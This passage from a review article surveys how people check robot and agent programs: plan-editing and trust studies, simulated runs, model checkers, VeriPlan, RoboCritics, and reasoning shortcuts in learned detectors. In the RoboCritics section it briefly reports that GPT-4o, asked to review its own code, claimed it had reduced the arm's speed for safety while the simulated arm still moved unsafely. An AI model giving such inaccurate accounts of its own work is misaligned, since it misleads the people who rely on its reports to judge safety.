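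Eighteen students each did one task with this interface and another with an ordinary interactive synthesiser, with 20 minutes per task. Eleven found a correct program with the new interface and five with the ordinary one (p = 0.09). Nearly everyone solved the easy task with either tool. On the two hard tasks, students succeeded in five of 12 attempts with the new interface and in none of 12 with the ordinary one (p = 0.037). The abstract's claim of a significantly higher success rate therefore holds only for the hard tasks. Analysing these separately is reasonable, because the ordinary synthesiser could not solve either one without help even in 100 minutes, but five successes is a small number.

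Even with the extra information, eight of the 18 participants began with a mistaken guess about the form of the answer. One of them told the synthesiser to concentrate on patterns with a certain kind of repetition, saw it try thousands of these without success, and gave up the idea. Others took much longer to notice their mistake. To limit the effect of wrong guesses, the synthesiser searched a preferred branch only to a fixed depth before going back to the rest. It had no similar safeguard for forbidden branches, so a user who wrongly excluded the right answer would have to remember to allow it again.

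Even users who knew what was wrong with a program couldn't always fix it. In one task, the pattern had to accept the months from 01 to 12. One participant got the synthesiser to produce a pattern that accepted 01 to 11 and only needed a 2 added to its last part. The interface didn't let the participant type this in, and the synthesiser, already deep in its search, didn't find the change before time ran out. Three of the seven people who failed with the new interface came about this close. Seven participants said they would have liked to enter part of a program themselves.

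Direct editing, which SmallStar already allowed, would meet that wish. Spoken corrections, as in the soccer system, are easier for people who don't want to look at code, but a model then has to work out which part of the program the speaker means.

Letting the software propose corrections for users to approve may not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues report that users of Peridot, an earlier system that asked them to confirm its guesses about what they wanted, tended to answer yes to everything.

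### Editing a plan before software carries it out

All of these systems let people improve a program over several attempts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a single round of editing with a larger sample and found that people often made good plans worse. Its 248 participants used a software agent to complete six everyday tasks, such as setting alarms, booking a flight and paying a credit card. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan for each task, and the agent carried it out one step at a time in a simulation. Three of the plans had flaws and three were correct.

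In their study, He and colleagues divided the participants into four groups. Two groups could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, and the other two could not. One group of each kind had to approve or change each action before the agent took it. The table compares the two groups in which the agent carried out the plan without asking for approval. The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5.

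| Task | Plan quality as written | Plan quality after editing | Correct results without editing | Correct results with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

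Editing the plan clearly helped only with the currency task, which required two exchanges. The plan put both exchanges in one step, but the agent performs only one action per step, so it always left out the second. Users could have fixed this by splitting the step, and the tutorial had explained the one-action rule. Even so, only about one in ten people who were allowed to edit the plan got the right result.

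Editing had the opposite effect in the alarm task. The plan was already correct, and every change risked dropping a detail. Editing lowered both the plan's quality and the share of correct results, and these differences were statistically significant. It also significantly lowered the quality of the plans for the repair, the flights and the trip, although the differences in their results could be due to chance. Users pressed the button for deleting a step 394 times, more than any other editing button, compared with 183 times for adding a step and 126 for splitting one.

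Approving each action could catch mistakes that editing the plan could not. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who could not edit the plan, approving each action raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%, so more than three quarters still did not get the right result.

### Trust that does not follow quality

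He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. They counted trust as calibrated when people trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. On average, trust was calibrated for 50% or 51% of plans in every group, which is what someone would get by trusting all six plans.

In the published figures, people in the groups that could not edit plans trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones, about 87% of the time. Some of this trust was reasonable, since the credit card plan usually worked despite its flaws. But between 80% and 89% of people in these groups trusted the currency plan, which never worked.

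Being able to edit the plans did not make people better at telling them apart. It lowered their confidence in the plans and increased their reported mental effort and frustration. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", and added that a couple had clearly needed another look.

These results do not transfer directly to robots. GPT-3.5-turbo was already old when the study appeared, and a current model would plan and execute better. The tasks were digital, the participants were paid and did not need the alarm or the flight themselves, and the rule that each step produces one action was specific to that system. The agent also worked from written instructions, so participants did not have to compare a plan with a task they had demonstrated.

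Studies with newer models still find a gap between how people feel about their review and what it achieves. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 24 spreadsheet users worked with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one condition, the agent asked clarifying questions and then showed a plan of at most seven sentences, which users could edit or run partway. Participants preferred this to an agent that started work immediately, and they needed fewer changes afterwards, but the finished spreadsheets were not notably different. Because the tasks were open-ended, the study is better evidence on whether planning improves the result than on whether people catch a definite error.

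In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a technology company a task designed around a definite error. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers noted in the instructions that the data did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent would invent the missing labels from some of the columns and then "predict" them from the same columns, which gave a meaningless accuracy of over 90%. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this fault.

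People who trusted AI more were more confident in their results, but their results were no better. Only two of the experts and none of the novices recognised the circular reasoning in their own model. The participants who understood their work best had finished 30% of it on average, compared with 76% for the others. With so few people, these comparisons are only suggestive, but they illustrate a drawback of careful review that the robot studies barely measured. A person who checks every condition in a long program may run out of time or patience before reaching the important one.

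### When a correction makes a program worse

Whether editing helps overall depends on how many programs are wrong to begin with. Let w be the share of programs that are wrong, f the share of these that users fix, and b the share of correct programs that users break. Then:

change in the share of correct programs = w × f − (1 − w) × b

The change is positive only if w is greater than b ÷ (b + f).

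The results of He and colleagues give rough estimates of how often editing fixes a wrong plan and how often it breaks a correct one. When the agent ran without asking for approval, editing fixed the currency task for 10% of people. In the alarm and flight tasks, it reduced correct results from 96.5% to 83.5% on average, so it broke about 13% of the plans that would have worked. At those rates, editing helps only if more than about 57% of plans are wrong. Among people who also approved each action, editing fixed about 13% of wrong plans and broke about 4% of correct ones, which lowers the threshold to about 25%. Three tasks are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation shows why an editing tool could help with a weak model and do harm with a better one, which leaves fewer mistakes to fix and more correct programs to break.

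In the soccer study, most programs had faults at the start, so there was a lot of room for corrections to improve them. Corrections were most likely to work when the user could see the fault, in the diagram or in a run, and the DSL could express the change. If the program got stuck for no visible reason, or the DSL lacked the necessary function, users could see that something was wrong and still be unable to fix it.

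Another risk is that a model applying a user's correction may change more than the user wanted, or follow the words too literally. Suppose the software has inferred "move every red object", and the user, who wants all the mugs put away, says that colour doesn't matter. The model could respond by deleting `is_red`. Although the correction is accurate, this edit would take the program further from what the user wants. The program never contained `is_mug`, so it would become "move every object", and the robot would put any plates on the shelf as well.

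Researchers have started to ask users about this kind of damage. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the questionnaire for a study of robot corrections includes an item on whether the robot "incorrectly updated parts of the task that were already correct". But users can only report what they notice, and after correcting one part of a task, they will probably look at that part first.

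Running the repaired program on the original scene would catch the mistake with the plate, because the plate stayed on the table in the demonstration. The same check might have caught some of the branches the soccer system deleted, if the system had kept the demonstrations and compared the new program with them. It would not catch damage to anything the demonstrations left out. If the table had held only the two red mugs, "move every object" would have passed, and the owner would have had to see the program run in a scene with a plate to notice the mistake.

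## Simulation and automatic checks that help the reviewer

Reviewers tend to picture the scene they demonstrated, and software can help by showing what the program does in other scenes. A simulated run shows what the robot would do from one starting arrangement. A model checker checks every run the program could produce in a simplified model of the world against a stated rule. Translating the program, or a rule it must obey, into plain language lets the reviewer compare it with what they meant.

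### Seeing the plan before the robot moves

A simulated run reveals only the faults that occur in its starting scene. A program with the instruction "move every red object" looks perfect on the table from the demonstration, but if a red candle is added, the simulated robot moves that too, and the mistake is obvious even to a reviewer who hasn't read the condition.

The soccer players watched simulated runs, but the study didn't compare them with a group that had no simulation. *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) did make such a comparison. In its system, Polaris, the user states goals, such as "resident alerted" and then "lunch delivered", and a planner works out the steps. A screen called the Plan Visualizer lists these steps over a map of the building. Tapping a step shows where everything would be after the robot finished it.

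The study had 32 participants at the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory, 17 with the Plan Visualizer and 15 without. They had ten minutes to program a robot to bring them a dirty cup and plate, wait while they washed the dishes, and put the dishes in a cupboard. Porfirio and colleagues worked out how many of the task's four objectives each program could achieve, and the fewest actions a person would have to perform for all four to succeed.

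The group that could see the plan did significantly better on this second measure (p = 0.017, one-tailed). Most of the other differences also favoured that group, but none was significant. Eight of the 17 people with the Plan Visualizer wrote a correct or nearly correct program, compared with six of the 15 without it.

The difference is small partly because some people hardly used the tool. Eight participants used it to check and fix their work, and their programs could achieve 3.6 of the four objectives on average. Four never opened it or opened it without looking through the steps, and they averaged 0.75. The tool may not have caused this gap, because people who are good at programming robots may also be more inclined to check their plans. Porfirio and colleagues recommend showing the plan automatically whenever the program changes. That might help people who forget to look, but two participants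 relied heavily on the tool and still could not repair their programs.

One mistake they describe is forgetting to make the robot wait until the clean dishes are on the drying rack. A missing condition like this is hard to notice in a list of goals. It may be easier to notice in a plan, where a person can follow the plate through each step and see it go into the cupboard without first going on the rack.

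### How a model checker finds a counterexample

A model checker works on a model, which is a simplified description of the world with a limited number of states and the moves between them. Suppose the owner of the mug-moving robot adds the rule "never carry a mug over the laptop". An engineer divides the table into six squares, with the laptop at the front centre and the shelf along the right-hand edge:

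```
back left      back centre     back right     | shelf
front left     LAPTOP          front right    | shelf
```

The program takes two mugs, one at a time. It grasps a mug, carries it to the right along its row and puts it on the shelf. In the demonstration, the mugs stood at the back left and front right, so neither passed over the laptop. The checker then proceeds as follows:

1. It lists the possible starting arrangements. Two mugs can occupy the five free squares in ten ways.
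2. It takes the rule as a formula: `always not (holding a mug and above the laptop)`.
3. From each starting arrangement, it follows the program one move at a time and tests the formula in every state it reaches. The program doesn't say which mug comes first, so the checker tries both orders.
4. When it reaches a state that breaks the rule, it stops and returns the moves that led there.

Here is what it returns:

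```
start     mug 1 at front left, mug 2 at back left, gripper empty
move 1    grasp mug 1
move 2    carry mug 1 to front centre     <- rule broken
```

This is a counterexample, a specific run that breaks the rule. Four of the ten arrangements have a mug at the front left, and all four lead to a violation. Someone who watched simulated runs from three randomly chosen arrangements would miss the fault about one time in five (0.6³ = 0.216).

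The engineer now changes the carrying routine so that it moves each mug to the back row before taking it to the right. The checker goes through all ten arrangements again and finds no violation, which proves that the program obeys the rule in this model. But in the model, the laptop is always at the front centre. If someone moves the laptop to the back centre, the new route takes a mug over it. To catch this, the engineer has to allow the laptop on any of the six squares, which makes 60 arrangements. Each additional object multiplies the number again, so engineers leave out whatever they think doesn't matter.

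Some counterexamples are longer. If a robot's actions sometimes fail, the rule may limit a probability, such as "the chance of dropping a mug must stay below 5%". No single run can break that rule. If the most likely ways of dropping a mug have a probability of 1% each, the checker has to return at least five of them. The survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) warns that counterexamples may be too complex for people to understand, because they can consist of many paths or a diagram with many states. In *Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language* (2018), Feng, Ghasemi and colleagues look for the smallest set of structured English sentences that describes how the robot comes to break the rule. They demonstrate the method on plans for warehouse robots.

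Trained people can struggle with raw output too. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) describes a test at the engineering company Bosch with 13 participants, who saw a model checker's output and then an explanation of the counterexample. With only the raw output, four of them had no opinion on which specification was inconsistent. Because the participants always saw the raw output first, any improvement with the explanation could come partly from a second look at the problem.

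### VeriPlan: model checking for people without training in logic

Someone has to write the rules that a model checker tests. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract them from the user's request. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and GPT-4 writes a plan for it. The study used written planning problems with no robot. In one, a family counsellor has to escort three relatives from a waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time. One relative quarrels with both of the others and can't be left alone with either.

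VeriPlan's rule translator turns the rules in the request into temporal logic and then back into English. The user ticks the correct ones and asks for new versions of the rest, then sets a flexibility slider for each rule. At full strictness, the checker rejects any plan that breaks the rule. At lower strictness, it tests the rule less often and reports a violation without rejecting the plan. After each check, VeriPlan lists the broken rules and GPT-4 tries again, for up to three attempts before the user has to change something.

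Twelve people each worked on two of the three tasks with four versions of the system. They rated the complete version's performance significantly higher than that of a version without the rule translator and that of GPT-4 alone (p = 0.001 for both). Removing only the sliders significantly lowered ratings of usefulness (p = 0.047) but no other ratings. All these measures are participants' opinions, so the study doesn't show how many more mistakes people caught.

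The interviews give some idea of how the translator helped. Without it, five of the 12 gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules and they couldn't correct it. One pointed out that if the rules were wrong, they would have to check every plan by hand anyway.

The sliders may have led people to give up rules they could have kept. The escort task is a version of the river-crossing puzzle, and it has a solution that breaks no rules. The counsellor first takes the relative who quarrels with both of the others, and later brings that person back to the waiting room for a while. One participant had never considered bringing anyone back until they saw a plan from the system that did. Another lowered the slider to 70% for the rule against relatives travelling unescorted, although the task described that rule as a hospital safety protocol. When a checker finds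 that a plan breaks a rule, a different plan might still satisfy it, but the user can't learn this from a list of broken rules. Ten participants wanted the system to suggest what to change.

Translating a rule back into English can also hide a mistake in the formula. VeriPlan's template for "There is a dinner party on Wednesday 6:00PM" uses the operator "eventually", so it allows the party to happen any time after Wednesday at six. A plan with dinner on Thursday would pass. VeriPlan uses a language model to translate the formula back into English, and that model could easily write "there is a dinner party on Wednesday at six", which is what the user meant.

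### Confirming a formula sentence by sentence

Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, reduces this risk by producing the English with fixed rules. The robot in this work follows instructions instead of learning from demonstrations. Given "Bring the green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it", GPT-4 writes a temporal-logic formula that amounts to this:

```
eventually (near toy
   and eventually (toy picked up
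      and eventually (near whiteboard
         and eventually (toy released at whiteboard))))
```

The software then lists the objects it found in the instruction, here the toy and the whiteboard in front of the toy, and asks the user whether they are the intended ones. Next, it converts the formula into a diagram of states, follows a path through the diagram to the goal, and describes each step by replacing symbols with stock phrases. The description of the first step starts with "I should be near the [green_plush_toy]" and adds that the robot should not have picked it up yet. If the user rejects the objects or the steps, they explain what is wrong, and GPT-4 writes a new formula from the explanation and its previous formula.

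The sentences are clumsy, but they depend only on the formula. If GPT-4 had put the whiteboard before the toy, the sentences would list the steps in that order, even if the user had asked for a different one.

The dialogue still leaves out some of what a formula allows. Quartey gives the example of `eventually (at kitchen and eventually at fridge)`, which also lets the robot visit the fridge before the kitchen. A list of steps would show this formula as "kitchen, then fridge", so a user who wanted the robot to stay away from the fridge until it had visited the kitchen would see no reason to object.

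Quartey tested the system on 150 instructions without letting anyone correct the formulas. Going by the published percentages, the steps were in the intended order for about 130 instructions, and the plan met every requirement for about 118. A careful user could have spotted the mistake in the dialogue for the roughly 20 instructions whose steps were in the wrong order. In a separate test, corrections through the dialogue raised the share of successful plans within a few turns. This is evidence that GPT-4 can use a correction, but we can't tell from it how often users would notice that one was needed.

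### Checks on the robot's motion

A line of code such as `move_to(x, y, z)` doesn't say how fast the arm will travel or what it will pass on the way. Kim, White and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCritics*, check these things by running the program on a simulated arm and analysing the recorded motion. Their system has five checks, which they call critics:

- **Joint speed:** how far each part of the arm moves between two recorded moments, divided by the time between them.
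- **Collisions:** how close the gripper comes to the objects around it.
- **Pinch points:** whether two parts of the arm come close enough together to trap a hand.
- **Gripper pose:** whether the gripper moves quickly in the direction its fingers point, which could stab someone.
- **Space:** how much of the permitted workspace the arm uses.

Each critic checks the program against rules that robotics engineers have stated in advance, so the user doesn't have to think of them. It returns "OK", a warning or an error. The user can press a button to send a warning to GPT-4o, which wrote the program and revises it in response.

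Eighteen people programmed a robot arm for three tasks, nine with the critics and nine without. Each program got two points for every critic that found no issue and one for every warning, for a maximum of ten:

| Task | With critics | Without critics | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.8 | 5.6 | 0.026 |
| Sorting | 6.7 | 5.4 | 0.027 |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.6 | 3.9 | 0.22 |

The critics also did the scoring, and only one group could see the faults that would lower its score. An improvement was therefore to be expected, and it is perhaps surprising that the scores stayed so far below ten. The score also doesn't measure whether the robot completed the task. One participant complained that an automatic fix left the arm stuck trying to avoid an object when it could have moved above it. Another admitted to pressing the fix buttons without reading the messages and hoping the code would work.

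Kim, White and colleagues also put the same rules in GPT-4o's prompt and asked it to review its own code. The resulting programs averaged 6.3 over the three tasks, compared with 7.7 when separate critics analysed the motion. GPT-4o would write that it had reduced the speed for safety, but the simulated arm would still move unsafely. Pinch points remained a problem with both methods, partly because the robot's library had few commands for avoiding them.

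A language model is a better reviewer when the mistake is in the logic of the program. In *SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026), one model writes a program and another compares it with the user's request and sends back objections. Conventional software then checks that every function exists and has valid arguments before the program runs in a simulator. With this review, the success rate rose from 2% to 98% on requests such as feeding someone a peach and then a banana, and from 24% to 76% on requests about positions, such as moving the rightmost banana to the left of a can. Generating a program took about four to five times as long.

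The complete system also stores pieces of successful programs for reuse. In a study with 12 novices, it raised the success rate for rearranging objects from 50% to 92% and reduced the average number of prompts participants needed from 5.8 to 1.9. For feeding a simulated patient, the success rate was slightly lower with it (67%) than without it (75%), apparently because that task needed many small, quick adjustments. Woods and Seifi found no significant differences in how participants rated the two systems.

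Because the reviewing model uses the user's request, it can flag a program that moves the wrong fruit, while none of the motion checks in RoboCritics would. But if the user forgets to mention something, the reviewing model has no more information about it than the model that wrote the program.

### Rules that nobody has stated

All of these automatic checks compare a program with a rule, safety limit or request that a person has already stated, but misinferred intent often concerns a rule that nobody has stated. If the owner's only rule is the one about the laptop, "move every red object" passes once the route is repaired. The rule "only mugs may move" would expose the error, but only if the model contains a red object that is not a mug. An engineer who built the model from the demonstration would have included two mugs and a plate, so the program would pass.

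| Fault | Simulated run | Model checker | Translation into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries a mug over the laptop from one corner | Visible if a mug starts in that corner | Found, given the rule about the laptop | The text doesn't mention the route |
| Moves red objects instead of mugs | Visible if the scene has a red candle or a blue mug | Found only with a rule about what may move, and a model that contains such an object | The word "red" is there to notice |
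| Takes a mug that a guest is still using | Visible if the scene includes the guest | Found only with a rule about guests | Nothing in the text refers to guests |

People may be able to state a rule once they see a case that calls for it. An owner who watches a simulated robot take a guest's mug will probably say that the robot should leave guests' mugs alone, even if they had never thought of it before. On this view, counterexamples and unusual scenes are useful mainly because they remind people of what they forgot to specify.

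The closest evidence comes from an experiment in *A Framework for Robot Programming in Cobotic Environments* (2018). Participants taught a Baxter robot an action by demonstration, and the software showed them what it had learned as a list of preconditions and effects. All of them understood and approved the list, but none pointed out that it didn't require the zone where the robot would put the object to be empty. When they then faced scenarios in which the action would fail, all of them easily noticed the missing condition.

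This also supports the suspicion that missing conditions are hard to notice by reading, although the experiment didn't compare them with wrong conditions. People may miss them partly because they expect a robot to have common sense. In one scenario where some zones were occupied, almost half of the participants expected Baxter to take this into account, though nothing in the list indicated it would.

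People could notice that a condition was missing, but most had trouble phrasing it as "zone A is empty" and instead offered instructions such as "Do not place the object on zone A, if it is occupied". *A Framework for Robot Programming in Cobotic Environments* recommends letting users pick from a list of ready-made conditions. A current language model could probably convert such instructions into conditions, but the user would then have to check the result.

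The experimenters knew which condition was missing and chose scenarios that would expose it. Software would have to find such scenarios without knowing what the person has left out. VeriPlan adds a little support, since five of its participants said that seeing their request as a list of rules helped them organise their thoughts and check that it was complete. But none of these studies tests whether counterexamples from a model checker lead people to state more of their unspoken rules.

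For the Baxter task, a general rule would have been enough to produce the right scene. Engineers could build in the rule "Never put an object where another one already stands" because it applies to almost any task, as they did with the speed limits in RoboCritics. A model checker would then return a run with an occupied zone, and the user could add the condition. No such general rule forbids putting a candle on a shelf, so the software would have to find that case by adding new objects to the scene, looking for one that the candidate programs treat differently, and showing the owner what the robot would do with it.

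## Errors beneath the program: perception and motor skills

Suppose the owner reads the program "move every red mug", watches it run in simulated scenes with a candle and a blue mug, and approves it. The robot's software then runs that program directly, but the robot can still put the wrong things on the shelf because the predicates `is_red` and `is_mug` and the skills `grasp` and `place` call software the owner hasn't seen. Each predicate uses a detector to turn camera images into "true" or "false", and each skill uses a routine to turn a target into motor commands.

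### Where a predicate gets its meaning

A planner or model checker uses `is_red` only as a label. If an engineer renamed it `p_2` throughout the program, every plan and proof would stay the same. Only the detector connects the label to red things in the world. Researchers use the term "symbol grounding" for this connection between symbols and raw sensor data.

An engineer can hand-code a detector for red as a range of colour values, train a neural network to detect it, or send the picture to a vision-language model and ask whether the object is red. In all three cases, the name is separate from the detector and may not match what it detects. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that people tend to assume a match, because names and meanings do match in ordinary logic programming.

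### Right answers from wrong concepts

Labelling every picture for every predicate takes a lot of work, so engineers often train detectors indirectly. They fix a rule, supply the correct final answers, and let the software adjust the detectors until the rule produces those answers. In a standard exercise, the software receives two pictures of handwritten digits and has to output their sum, without labels for the individual digits.

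Marconato and colleagues give a case with only two training examples: a 4 and a 5 make 9, and a 3 and a 2 make 5. Reading the digits correctly gives the right sums, but so does this:

| Digit in the picture | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong reading that also fits | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The wrong reading turns 4 and 5 into 3 and 6, which still make 9, and turns 3 and 2 into 1 and 4, which still make 5. This is a reasoning shortcut: the detectors produce correct training answers through wrong concepts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define it by two conditions that hold together:

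```
L(p, D, K) = the highest value that any detectors of this kind can reach
p(C | X)  differs from  p*(G | X)
```

D is the set of training examples and K is the rule. L is the log-likelihood, which rises with the probability the system gives to the correct answers. p(C | X) is the probability that the detectors assign to each set of concepts given an image, and p*(G | X) is the true one. So training has gone as well as it can but the concepts are still wrong, and training for longer on the same examples won't help.

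If each image shows definite concepts and each set of concepts has one correct answer, it is possible to count the readings that fit:

```
number of readings α with K(α(g)) = K(g) for every g in the training examples
```

Here g is the true set of concepts and α(g) is the set the detectors output for it. In the digit example, suppose the software reads each picture separately. It can read the 4 as anything from 0 to 9 and the 3 as anything from 0 to 5, provided that it reads the 5 and the 2 as the remainders. That gives 10 × 6 = 60 readings, and 59 of them are shortcuts. Adding two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, would eliminate all 59. The 5 can then only be a 5, which fixes the 4 and the 3, and the 3 fixes the 2.

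### When shortcuts arise

The number of possible shortcuts depends on the rule, the combinations of concepts in the training examples, what the training rewards, and which detectors the network can learn. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues showed that covering every combination isn't always enough to prevent shortcuts. They trained three kinds of system to add two pictured digits, using all possible pairs. Among runs with nearly perfect answers, between 83% and 100% had learned a shortcut, depending on the system. These networks processed both pictures together, so they could, for example, mix up which digit was on the left. When the network had to process each picture separately, no run learned a shortcut.

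Handling the digits separately failed when the examples were one-sided. In another test, the training set held only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, and the two digits in each pair were either both even or both odd. The predicted sums scored between 85 and 99 on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both misses and false alarms, but the predicted digits scored below 1.

The same paper includes a test on real dashcam pictures, in which the software had to choose among actions such as stopping and turning left. It scored 71 for the actions and 39 for the 21 concepts behind them, such as whether the road was clear. When the software was also given labels for the concepts, its concept score rose to about 61 and its action score fell to 68. All of these results come from classifiers working on stored images. They show that the problem occurs in practice, but not how often it affects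 robots.

### The mug program with faulty detectors

Suppose an engineer trains `is_red` on pictures in which every red object is a mug and every mug is red. At least three detectors would pass:

| Object | Detects red things | Detects mugs | Detects red mugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug (in training) | true | true | true |
| Blue plate (in training) | false | false | false |
| Blue mug (new) | false | true | false |
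| Red candle (new) | true | false | false |

Suppose an owner who wants the red objects moved approves "move every red object". If the network has learned to detect mugs instead, the robot takes the blue mug and leaves the red candle. The ambiguity of the original demonstration has returned in the detector, but now the owner can't read which interpretation the software chose, because the program's text is the same for all three possible detectors.

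More varied pictures would fix that, but not every case. Suppose the engineer trains both detectors from recordings of which objects people moved, using the rule that an object moves if `is_mug` and `is_red` are both true. The order of the two conditions doesn't matter, so `is_mug` could end up detecting redness and `is_red` could end up detecting mugs. "Move every red mug" would then work perfectly, even with blue mugs and red candles on the table. But if the owner deletes `is_red` because all the mugs should go to the shelf, the robot will move everything red, even though the correction was right and the program text now says what the owner wants.

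Marconato and colleagues describe the same danger on the road. A car that must stop for pedestrians or red lights can confuse the two and still stop whenever it should. If engineers reuse its detectors in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when there are people in the road. Programs are made readable so that people can change them, but a change can make swapped detectors cause failures. A model checker would not catch the swap, because it proves properties of the program's symbols and assumes that the detectors are correct.

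### Remedies and what they cost

The 2026 overview compares ten remedies. These are some of the main ones:

| Remedy | What it helps to rule out | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts themselves | Wrong readings of the labelled cases | Expensive, and may require every combination of concepts |
| Label a few typical pictures of each concept | Wrong readings, if pictures of one concept look alike to the network | Fails for concepts with no typical appearance |
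| Train on several tasks at once | Readings that fail any of the tasks | Needs answers for every task, and the right tasks may not be obvious |
| Require that the concepts suffice to redraw the picture | Merging two concepts into one | Misses swaps, and is hard with real photographs |
| Process each object separately | Confusing one object's properties with another's | Something must first separate the objects |

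For the swapped mug detectors, a second set of recordings in which people moved every red object would be enough, because the two predicates would no longer play the same role. Choosing the extra task takes care, though. For the digits, Marconato and colleagues suggest asking for the product as well as the sum. This reduces the possible readings from 60 to four, rather than to the single correct one as they state, because 4 and 5 could still be swapped without changing the sum of 9 or the product of 20, and so could 2 and 3.

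None of these remedies is reliable on realistic images yet. The overview lists four that researchers have tried on the driving pictures, including labelling the concepts, and none prevented all shortcuts.

Engineers can instead look for doubtful predicates by training several sets of detectors on the same answers, pushing the sets to differ, and comparing their results. In the driving example, the sets agree about green lights but disagree about pedestrians and red lights, which shows that the training answers left the meanings of those two predicates ambiguous. Five to ten sets are enough in practice, so the method mainly requires computing time. It does not repair the detectors, but people can use the results to decide which labels to pay for.

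Robotics has begun to use the kind of training in which shortcuts can arise. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns predicates from pictures of real robots. The system can learn from labels for whether a picture satisfies a safety rule, without a label for every predicate. One example condition combines "the cup is fragile" with "the cup is near the table edge". If most of the fragile cups in the pictures stood near an edge, the system could not learn to tell the two predicates apart from that label alone. Ye and colleagues report that the learned predicates also work on new tasks with the same safety concepts. This is evidence against the worst shortcuts, because a badly wrong detector would tend to fail on a new task.

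### Predicates that the software invents

When an engineer's vocabulary is too small, software can add to it. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A system that must define "grandparent" using only "mother" and "father" invents a predicate `inv`, which is true if A is the mother or father of B. Gentili and colleagues ask language models to replace such placeholders with meaningful names, here "parent", and found this promising in tests on hand-written rules. A person can check the name because the definition uses familiar words.

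Predicates invented for robots are often defined by a measurement or a neural network, which makes their names harder to check. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar et al., 2025) uses both kinds. A vision-language model looks at a few demonstrations and proposes predicates, along with synonyms and opposites. The software adds thresholds on measured quantities where these are available, then keeps the small set of predicates that makes planning work best. In one simulated burger task, it kept `empty_hands`. In another, it used the condition that a finger measurement is at most 0.5 for the same purpose. In a simulated kitchen, the predicate that becomes true when the robot turns on a burner is that the burner's height coordinate exceeds 1.59. Presumably the simulator changed that coordinate whenever the burner came on. The predicate was good enough for planning, but nobody reading it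 would guess that it meant the burner was on.

Selecting predicates for usefulness is common. *ExoPredicator* (2025) has a language model describe new predicates in words and then turn them into Python, and it favours sets that lead the planner to plans like the successful demonstrations. A reviewer can at least read the Python. But selecting for usefulness does not check whether a predicate's name fits, so a misnamed predicate that is true at the right moments will score as well as an aptly named one.

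In *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model first proposes how each action should change a predicate, for instance that putting a toy in the box makes the predicate true. The software then trains a neural detector to match that pattern in the demonstrations. Any visible feature that changed at the same moments would also match. In the table-cleaning task, every training demonstration starts with an empty hand, two toys on the table and the wiper in the box, while tests can start with the wiper already in the robot's hand and more toys elsewhere. Success in such tests is indirect evidence that the detectors have learned more than a coincidence. Across seven simulated and real settings, the method succeeded two to four times as often as methods that rely on prompting alone.

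### Do the names fit on a real robot?

The most direct robot evidence comes from Athalye and colleagues, who tested their system on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. A vision-language model named the predicates and judged whether they were true from the robot's camera images. After six demonstrations of tidying and wiping a table, the system produced a correct plan in all 15 tests. After ten demonstrations with a juicer, it did so in 10 of 15. When the researchers inspected the failures on the real robot, they found that the learned rules were right and that every failure came from misjudging a predicate in the scene.

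The model could not reliably tell whether a cup stood under a particular valve of the juicer. The researchers tried naming the predicate `UnderWasteValve`, `ReadyToReceiveWaste` and `WithinWasteRegion`, and it failed under all three names, though each would have looked fine to a reviewer. They ended up marking the two areas on the table by hand, so the 10 successes include that help.

These are ordinary recognition errors, not reasoning shortcuts, because nobody trained the model on the robot's task. They may be rarer now, since the model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is several generations old. But with any model, it would matter that the system records "false" when the model answers "unknown". The system could therefore treat a condition such as "no person is near the mug" as true because a cupboard door hides the person.

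None of these robot studies appears to have asked people what they thought a predicate's name meant and compared their answers with what the detector does.

### Skills that fail and skills that do something else

Every extra step gives a program another chance to fail. If each of n steps works with probability p, and failures are independent, the whole run succeeds with probability pⁿ:

| Each step works | Run of 10 steps | Run of 30 steps |
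|---|---|---|
| 97% of the time | 74% | 40% |
| 99% of the time | 90% | 74% |
| 99.5% of the time | 95% | 86% |

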